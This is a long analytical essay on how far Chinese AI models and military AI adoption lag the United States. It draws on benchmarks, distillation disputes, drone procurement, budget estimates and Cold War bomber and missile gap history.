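The two lags in months come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). Tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch's index gives weight to hard mathematics, where K3 is weak. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported both the web-code and the FrontierMath results. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

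The cyber results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing centers. The testers also tried K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best American models. K3 could therefore probably break into a small, badly defended network if someone gave it a foothold.

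*On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* put K3 at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. It added that this "is less months than before, but the months are denser now," meaning that each month of lag covers a larger difference in capability when AI improves faster.

The gap in points on Epoch's index hasn't closed steadily. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, shows it shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP later put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a five-point gap that equals a little over four months at the usual rate of progress. Extrapolating from the first two figures would have put China ahead long before K3.

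### The estimates of autumn 2026

Reports since the summer disagree on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation.

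Both can be right, because a percentage gap shrinks as leading models approach the top score on a test, even if the follower takes just as long to match them. A nine-month gap would also not be new. It is well within the range Epoch has measured since 2023 and only a month longer than CAISI found in the spring.

Timing alone can produce a figure like Ahmed's. A lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model, and it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better one. On Epoch's index, K3 matched American models from February and March 2026. If no Chinese lab had improved on K3 by late November, the same method would have given a lag of about nine months, even though Chinese labs had not slowed down. An estimate published the week after a Chinese release will nearly always show a smaller lag than one published the week before.

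### Why the lag stays short

Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two prominent Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Computing power limits the size of the models a lab can train and the number of experiments it can run.

Export controls are one cause of the shortage, since China's own chips are much weaker. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. According to Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chip would perform worse than the best one it already sold. Chinese developers get around some controls by smuggling chips or renting foreign hardware over the internet, according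 to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much the controls hold back Chinese models, because nobody can observe how well Chinese labs would have done with all the chips they wanted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 showed the controls were working, since the American lead had held. But that lead was a few months, while the Chinese labs had roughly a tenfold disadvantage in computing. Scarcity also pushed those labs to economize. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

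The lag stays short partly because knowledge leaks from the leader, as it did from o1 to R1. Epoch mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new American method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. That would help explain why the lag has stayed at several months for years instead of disappearing.

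Distillation gives followers a further advantage, and it is the one American companies object to most. Anthropic has accused four Chinese firms of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to SCSP, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the counts. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai points out that Anthropic used its first accusation to defend export controls on chips, which Anthropic favors.

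Even if the counts are right, they don't match the strength of the models very well. Moonshot built a stronger model than Alibaba with about an eighth as many alleged exchanges, and DeepSeek stayed near the front with hardly any. Distillation could still be important, since the counts are minimums and cover different periods, and a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model a lot. But it's hard to believe that distillation explains most of the Chinese labs' progress.

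Epoch estimates that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It also transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on R1's outputs, the small model scored 84 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97. On a set of advanced science questions, it scored 34 percent to R1's 72. A lab that relies on distillation may therefore look closer to the frontier on some tests than on others, as K3 does. Other causes could produce the same pattern, though, and SCSP warns that test scores alone can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

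tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's progress into a part it produces at home and a part it derives from the United States, through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They argue that the current lag is less informative than the lag that would exist if American labs slowed down and left China less to copy.

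Chinese labs also help each other by publishing their work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how most of them release their models' weights and code. By March 2026, outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. But open publication is a weaker explanation for a shrinking gap than it seems, because American labs can read the same papers and download the same models.

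The United States has a funding advantage. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. American companies are building single data centers that will each cost tens of billions of dollars. In April, Epoch expected that the gap would not narrow much over the next two or three years, and it quoted the head of Zhipu, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap might be widening. K3's release three months later made that forecast look too cautious, at least for a while. Epoch's reasons still stand. It also argued that labs with more computing power can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, an advantage that could matter more each year.

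### What the scores leave out

Public tests cover only models that labs have released to at least some outsiders, and the American labs have been holding back some of their strongest. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the company did not announce it until April 7, and then released it only to selected partners. The blogger scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at about 161, well above K3's preliminary 155.5.

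This measures the gap by how long China will take to reach the current American level, instead of how long ago the United States was at China's current level. scaling01 extends the trend for Chinese models and expects them to match Mythos Preview's score around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. That is twice the lag scaling01 calculated for K3 by looking backward, though a single good Chinese release could make this forecast wrong. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer before release, which would hide perhaps another month of the American lead.

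A second problem is that developers know which tests people watch. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) reported that K3 showed "some brittleness which smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned the model to well-known tests at the expense of other work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the 35 tests for which Moonshot chose to publish results are consistent with his suspicion. None of them covers cybersecurity or work with very long documents, and 24 concern images or agents. American developers also choose which results to advertise, so the best evidence about either country's models comes from outside testers who keep their questions private.

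Scores also measure how well one copy of a model does one task, but not how many copies a country can run. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after K3's release because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. If Kahl's estimate of each country's computing power is right, the United States could run five times as many copies as China of an equally good and efficient model. This advantage could matter more than a few months' difference in quality for work that many copies can share, such as searching software for flaws.

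Efficiency can offset some of that. V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. Because Kimi K3's weights are open, American companies with plenty of chips can run it on a larger scale than Moonshot can.

### Where a two-year lag exists

No measurement of the overall gap between frontier models in 2026 reaches two years. The longest gap Epoch has found since 2023 was 14 months, and scaling01's highest estimate of how long Chinese models will take to match Mythos Preview is only slightly longer. The German broadcaster DW writes that China used to be up to five years behind, so two years may once have been a reasonable figure, but it is now badly out of date for the models.

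One estimate does reach two years for particular uses. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (June 2026), a Chinese essay based mainly on users' experience instead of test scores, judged that Chinese models had roughly caught up in ordinary conversation in Chinese and among small models that run on a personal computer. It forecast that they would need one to two years to match American models as agents on long, complicated programming jobs, where they lost track of information or got stuck in loops. Dependable use by companies around the world would take two to four years, partly because of regulation and a lack of trust. These are one writer's forecasts, made a month before K3 came out, but a high score on short questions wouldn't refute them. They concern the long, unsupervised work that matters most if AI is to do a large share of research and engineering.

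The American lead is longest in chips, where two years is an underestimate. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, still performs worse than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. That puts China's best chip of 2026 about four years behind. China can make up for some of this by using more chips or obtaining foreign ones, which is how its models can be only months behind despite the hardware gap. A pause in training new models would not shorten the chip lead unless chipmakers stopped work as well.

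## The gap in weapons and forces

A better model or chip changes a war only once a unit can fight with it. During the US Navy's clashes with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, one warship's captain delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites this as an example of what happens when new software arrives without training or doctrine. The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment by a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight.

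The best public evidence on China's obstacles comes from Chinese specialists. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss barriers to military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of them, and engineers and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead.

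These articles are now four to six years old, and their writers may not have known about secret programs. Criticizing the PLA in print can also damage a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to improve something as evidence of a weakness. That inference is sensible, but it may be wrong when an engineer recommends an improvement to get more research money. Steckler, by contrast, interviewed Americans and Ukrainians in 2025 and 2026. Comparing the two studies can suggest who is ahead at each step from model to fighting unit, but not by how much.

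### From a trained model to a working weapon

Military AI needs data that isn't public, such as secret images of equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. American forces should have far more of it, since they have fought often and the PLA has not fought a war in over four decades. But they use it poorly. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled, and the Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. The Chinese experts Bresnick cites described more basic problems. Some at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it, and others worried that exercises were too small and too easy to prepare an AI system for battle. The United States is probably ahead in military data, though much of its advantage is unused.

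The next step is to fit the model into a weapon. Frontier models run in data centers, but a small drone has to carry its own computer and battery. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, and reasoning models take far too long to make decisions in battle. A seven-month lead in frontier models therefore does very little to improve small drones.

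Much simpler AI already helps a great deal. According to a 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. These drones still need a pilot, and many now trail a fiber-optic cable so the enemy can't jam the pilot's signal.

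The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips for drones, and probably in sensors. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that China's sensors were much lower in quality than the best foreign ones. But rivals can still obtain advanced hardware. Russia has obtained Nvidia's drone processors through gray-market dealers, despite having a weaker electronics industry than China.

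Each weapon then has to work with everything else a force uses. Some of Bresnick's authors said that Chinese developers were building combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards, and that the PLA struggled to combine information from radar, sonar and other sensors. They also noticed that the US military had postponed expanding its uncrewed forces while it tried to make its existing systems work together. In Ukraine, where hundreds of systems may operate at once along the front, soldiers sometimes jam their own side's drones. Neither the United States nor China has had to manage so many systems operating so close together.

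Testing makes a lead harder to define. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which makes sense when drones are cheap enough to abandon if they fail. The writers Bresnick studied thought the PLA lacked standards for testing AI weapons, and he counts this among the PLA's most serious problems.

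The dates on which weapons enter service can be a misleading measure of who is ahead, because a country with weak tests can field a weapon sooner and then discover that it doesn't work. The American Switchblade, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target, would have counted as a lead by that measure. But its makers had not tested it thoroughly enough against jamming, and it did badly in Ukraine.

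### Buying, and the Replicator program

The Pentagon buys slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. Steckler points out that the Army needed 12 years to replace a fitness test of pushups, sit-ups and a run. Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, even though the service wants to spend the money on a drone that copes better with jamming. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled leaving a House committee feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes" after he asked for money to experiment and members demanded a line-by-line account.

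The PLA seems quicker to start small projects. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, but they found none for a major weapons system. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. But 11 of the top 15 contract winners were state-owned firms and research institutes with defense ties.

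The 2,090 notices that list a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, enough to buy two or three Switchblades. Contracts this small are more likely to pay for software, prototypes and services than for a fleet. *China's AI Arsenal* argues that fast, cheap experiments will help the PLA learn even when some of them fail. That seems right, but an award notice shows only that someone got a contract, and a prototype can still be dropped before it reaches a unit.

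American officials call this problem the "valley of death" between a prototype and production at scale. Replicator was their most ambitious attempt to cross it. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced the program in August 2023. The Pentagon planned to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

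The Replicator initiative had fielded hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) takes that number from a former defense official, and several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) much the same. Most of the drones were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each.

The budget made the target hard to reach. The Pentagon sought to move $300 million from other programs and got another $200 million from Congress for 2024. The full $500 million would have bought 5,000 Switchblades at $100,000 each, or 500,000 drones at $1,000 each. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

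Two officials involved in Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was to blame. The money came through the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers making purchase decisions may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its munition. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could rarely move that fast. Better AI would not have solved these problems, and a pause in training frontier models would hardly have made them worse.

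Replicator's former director, T.S. Allen, was more positive, saying that the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). MeriTalk reported that thousands more drones were on contract. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the program had changed how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hicks and Sherman (2026) write in *Move Fast and Scale* that Replicator "was never just about buying drones", though Hicks had promised a number of drones by a set date. The Pentagon later moved the program to a new group under Special Operations Command. If the contracted drones arrived in 2026, Replicator was about a year late, but the Pentagon keeps the exact count secret.

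Hicks and Sherman also say that an earlier effort to clear obstacles for selected programs brought weapons into service two to four years sooner on average. They are judging their own work, and they had picked programs that already looked promising. But even a quarter of that saving would be six to 12 months, about as long as the American lead in models. Better purchasing could therefore gain the United States as much time as it would lose from a six-month pause in model training.

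### Drone production

Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. At that rate, 900 drones would last less than two and a half hours. The comparison with Replicator is a little unfair, because most of Ukraine's drones are small and pilots steer them by video over a nearby front line. The Congressional Research Service notes that a war in the Pacific would require much longer ranges. Still, the US military's whole fleet has had only a few thousand drones for decades.

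Chinese companies hold more than 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones and 90 percent of the American market. They also supply many of the batteries and rare-earth minerals used in drones, and China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips used in flight control and communications. The United States restricts Chinese components in its weapons, and one manufacturer said that building drones in America is "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. Some drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors and batteries. A Ukrainian company working with a British partner won a Pentagon competition for cheap attack drones with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

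China is clearly ahead in the capacity to make small drones, but its share of the camera drone market doesn't show how many military drones it has. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that it is impossible to quantify accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its forces. Factories also need time to switch from camera drones to weapons, so China's advantage would probably matter more in a long war than in a short one.

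The United States can move faster when it buys something simple. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the kind of advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth, because cheap versions spread easily to smaller states and armed groups. LUCAS suggests that a richer country can also catch up by copying a poorer one.

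The US Army now aims to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years through a program called SkyFoundry. Steckler expects quarrels over budgets and paperwork to be the first obstacles to fade in a war, as they did after Pearl Harbor, when the government set up a War Production Board within weeks. But even with more money, the country couldn't immediately make parts that no American factory produces. Ukraine has been trying for years to do without Chinese components and still depends on them. In a war with China, the United States would lose its main supplier of parts just when it needed the most drones.

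### Training, doctrine and combat experience

The US Army has been experimenting with pairing drones and helicopters since 2006, when a brigade used them together in Iraq. The brigade's commander said that missions succeeded up to 95 percent of the time when the two worked together, compared with 80 percent when they operated alone. From 2014, the Army tried to make such teams permanent by giving Apache helicopter units an aging surveillance drone, the Shadow. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left it behind when they deployed to combat, but the Army kept the program until 2025.

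Steckler served in one of these units, and the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion partly for sticking with the pairing. He blames a culture that rewards people for reporting success. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center dismissed calls for more drones, saying the Army already had more uncrewed systems than anyone else. That may well have been true, but getting more of them early didn't give the Army a good way to use them.

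Training people also takes time. Ukrainian soldiers say that a new drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 in 2025. The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Human oversight also limits how fast a unit can act, and faster software would not shorten waits that come from the rules of engagement. Pilots remember waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

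The PLA has thought hard about how AI will change war but has had little chance to test its ideas. *China's AI Arsenal* points out that training operators quickly and avoiding the destruction of friendly drones matter as much as drone quality. Bresnick has also questioned whether the PLA has enough people with technical skills, and whether a force with centralized decision-making can benefit fully from AI advice. The United States has more combat experience than China, but Ukraine and Russia have far more experience than either of a war in which both sides use huge numbers of drones.

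### Comparing military AI budgets

Some people try to avoid these complications by comparing budgets. In 2023 Alexandr Wang put the PLA's AI spending at 1 to 2 percent of its budget and the Pentagon's at 0.1 to 0.2 percent. On those figures, China's share was 5 to 20 times the American share.

Shares of different budgets say little about who spends more. CSET puts China's military spending at several hundred billion dollars a year. The table assumes $300 billion for China and uses $700 billion for the United States, roughly the Pentagon's 2020 budget:

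| What the estimate counts | AI spending per year | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| PLA, using Wang's percentages | $3 billion to $6 billion | 1–2% |
| PLA, using public contracts with a stated value | $0.27 billion | 0.09% |
| Pentagon, using Wang's percentages | $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.1–0.2% |
| Pentagon, using the estimate of AI research and development that Scharre cited in 2021 | $5 billion | 0.7% |

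The estimate that Scharre cited puts the share of the Pentagon's budget spent on AI level with Wang's figure for the PLA. It would also be wrong to conclude from public contracts alone that the PLA's share is smaller than even Wang's figure for the Pentagon. McFaul and colleagues had no classified contracts, 767 of their notices gave no value, and they were missing a set of contracts from early 2023.

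The estimates differ so much partly because there is no agreed definition of AI spending. If an army fits a $300 guidance module to a $700 drone, one accountant might record $300 of AI spending and another $1,000. With a combat aircraft, the difference could be tens of millions of dollars. Military budgets also exclude the nearly $50 billion that venture capitalists put into defense technology in 2025.

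A dollar also buys more in some countries than in others. American factory workers earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones, and a drone without Chinese parts costs more than one full of them. Even a perfect comparison of budgets would measure effort rather than results. The US Army, for example, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the Apache and Shadow teams.

Changes over time in a single set of records are more useful. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, though their counts work out to 20 percent. The total value of the awards rose 12.5 percent. This suggests the PLA is buying more AI, unless it merely became more willing to publish its contracts.

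### What parades, secrecy and exercises can show

China's September 2025 parade showed that the country had built at least one of each aircraft on display, but it could not show how many work, how well they fly themselves when jammed, or whether anyone has trained to use them. Chinese state media may also exaggerate what new systems can do.

A delivered product is better evidence of China's ability to draw on private industry than a prototype on a truck. Defense One (2025) described the TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper, as one of the first complete military systems that a company outside state ownership is known to have supplied to the PLA.

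Secrecy makes the comparison harder on both sides. Hicks said the Pentagon would reveal details of Replicator "at a time and place and manner of our choosing", and some members of Congress complained that they couldn't get enough information to judge it. In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress that the program had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft. Secrecy can hide delays as well as breakthroughs, and a Chinese analyst who believed him would have overestimated the American force, at least that summer.

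Each country's experts may therefore be too impressed by the other's publicity. They know their own side's failures in detail but see mostly the other side's successes. Several Chinese experts whose work Bresnick reviewed pointed to publicly reported American tests as evidence that the United States was pulling ahead. American experts have increasingly worried that China has overtaken the United States, and Chinese parades add to that worry.

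Exercises are better evidence than parades because the equipment has to work, but the organizers decide how hard an exercise is. In one American test, Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The test was useful because the Marines were trying to win. The Army, by contrast, published papers praising its Apache and Shadow teams as late as 2024, months after announcing the end of the program.

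### The gap by domain

The United States is ahead in decision support because it has used its main system on a large scale in war. According to a US intelligence official, computer vision raised the number of targets that operators could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If they could process 5,000 targets a day, something other than AI limited the pace of the strikes. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

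Maven began in 2017, and the PLA was still asking for comparable tools in 2023 and 2024. That gap of six or seven years is a poor measure of the Chinese lag, because the PLA can start with today's models and skip most of Maven's early work. A better measure would be the date on which a PLA headquarters can process as many targets as an American one, with the same accuracy, but outsiders can't observe that.

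China's advantage in small, cheap drones is in factories and parts. Measuring this gap in years makes some sense, as the time the United States would need to build the same capacity. The Army's plan implies two or three years for the drones themselves. But Replicator had about as long to deliver far fewer drones, and the plan doesn't guarantee a supply of parts. Because people still steer most of these drones, a slowdown in frontier AI would barely change how long the United States needs.

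Large uncrewed combat aircraft offer the clearest comparison, because analysts could measure the time between the dates when each country first gives a squadron a working aircraft of a given type. Pentagon officials reportedly believed after the 2025 parade that China was ahead, but appearing in a parade doesn't mean an aircraft is ready for a squadron. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is close for aircraft such as Anduril's uncrewed wingman, which have room for computers and sensors that a small drone can't carry. Either country could be ahead, and the gap could be short.

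For uncrewed ships and submarines, "two years behind" has no clear meaning yet, because both navies are still working out what these vessels can do and there is no finished capability for one of them to reach first. An executive at the American company Blue Water Autonomy told Steckler that uncrewed ships are still worse than people at spotting whales, and wondered who would clean up when a seagull flies into an engine intake with no crew aboard. Chinese authors complained of weak underwater sensors and the difficulty of communicating with submerged vehicles at long range.

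The gap in combat experience also can't be measured in years. The PLA has gone more than 40 years without a war, but that doesn't put it 40 years behind the United States. It might learn far more from six months of war, though many people would die, than from another ten years of peace. American experience also came largely from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no large drone force and little means of jamming American signals. Some of that experience would help in a war with China, but some might mislead American forces.

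## How earlier claims of a military gap turned out

The Pentagon officials who judged China's drones from a parade did what their predecessors had done with Soviet bombers in the 1950s. On July 13, 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched 28 new Soviet Bison bombers fly past in three groups. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed. By 1956, the official estimate was that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

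Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how belief in this "bomber gap" ended. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found ones ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so it was making only about half as many. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The two sides were still arguing in October 1957, when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Air Force then dropped its forecast of a large bomber fleet and, according to Kaplan, used the same number, 500, in its missile forecast.

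### The missile gap

The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), in August 1957. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States planned to have 65 of its own by 1961.

The agencies lowered their forecast over the next two years, but not nearly enough. The table compares the estimate they approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had:

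| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

American intelligence agencies predicted, only about five months ahead, that the Soviets would have 35 launchers by mid-1960. The Soviets reached that number two years late. The agencies also expected them to have 140 by mid-1961, but they still had fewer than that in mid-1963. Both predictions were therefore off by at least as long as the lag that people now fear in AI.

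Better photographs settled the matter. American U-2 spy planes had never covered most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles, and the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Over the next year, satellites showed that many suspected missile sites were something else. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing.

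In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, according to a document reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that was too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who put the true totals at four Soviet ICBMs and about 40 American ones. The Soviets had 38 launchers by mid-1962, close to Ellsberg's figure for the United States. They were therefore most of a year behind in missiles ready to fire, although Americans had feared a Soviet lead.

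The September estimate also forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Once analysts could see what the Soviets had deployed, they could predict later deployment quite well.

They also learned why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and used fuel that crews couldn't leave in it for long. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. Although the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, it was not the first to build a useful force of them.

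The Soviet Union was still a formidable missile power. It had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. The agencies admitted that the Soviet Union seemed to want more of these than they had thought.

### The dissenters, and what the United States built

The intelligence staffs of the Army and Navy came closest to the truth. In early 1960 they predicted 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. Even these figures were far too high, but few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force would have weakened the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles. The head of naval intelligence, Keith Brewer, also had a poor record. For years after the first Soviet atomic test, he had refused to believe it had happened.

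The dissent never reached some of the people who most needed to hear it, including analysts at RAND, which advised the Air Force and received only the Air Force's figures. They tested their conclusions by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought they were being cautious. They didn't know that other agencies expected as few as 50. The tests didn't help them much, because even their lowest assumption was too high.

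John F. Kennedy also used the missile gap against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 presidential campaign, according to War on the Rocks. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the earlier bomber gap and was skeptical of the missile gap, but he couldn't publicly explain why without revealing the U-2 flights.

Bird and Bird write that Sputnik and the Soviet missile test led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The mistaken estimates were only one reason for this buildup. American bombers sat on a few exposed bases, so silos and submarines would have made sense even against a modest Soviet force, though that doesn't explain why the country needed so many missiles.

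The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American sprint brought closer a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The sprint probably did make that world arrive sooner, but American restraint is unlikely to have prevented it, because the Soviets had already tested their own ICBM.

### A German bomb, a Soviet bomb and other surprises

Fear of a German atomic bomb was the main reason many scientists supported the Manhattan Project, the American program to build one. But Hitler decided against a full effort in June 1942, after his advisers said a bomb would take three or four years. The American project used 0.4 percent of the country's economic output in 1944. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still says the scientists were "surely right" to press for it in 1942, given how little they knew. A government can be wrong about a rival and still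 make a reasonable decision, but the mistake is harder to excuse if officials have an easy way to learn more and don't use it.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb. Its analysts thought the first Soviet weapon would most likely be ready in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, almost four years earlier. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had given them a great deal of help, so the American rush to beat Germany, which wasn't building a bomb, also helped the Soviet Union build one sooner.

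The Soviet biological weapons program is a more troubling case because it also involved a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments suspected a weapons program but didn't grasp its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and officials who thought these weapons had little military use may have expected Moscow to agree.

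In 2021, China also reportedly surprised American intelligence officials by testing hypersonic missiles, according to Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and are harder to track than ballistic ones. The US lag in this technology was real and lasted until at least April 2023, when the Defense Department acknowledged that it was still behind, according to *Pentagon* (Ziezulewicz, 2023).

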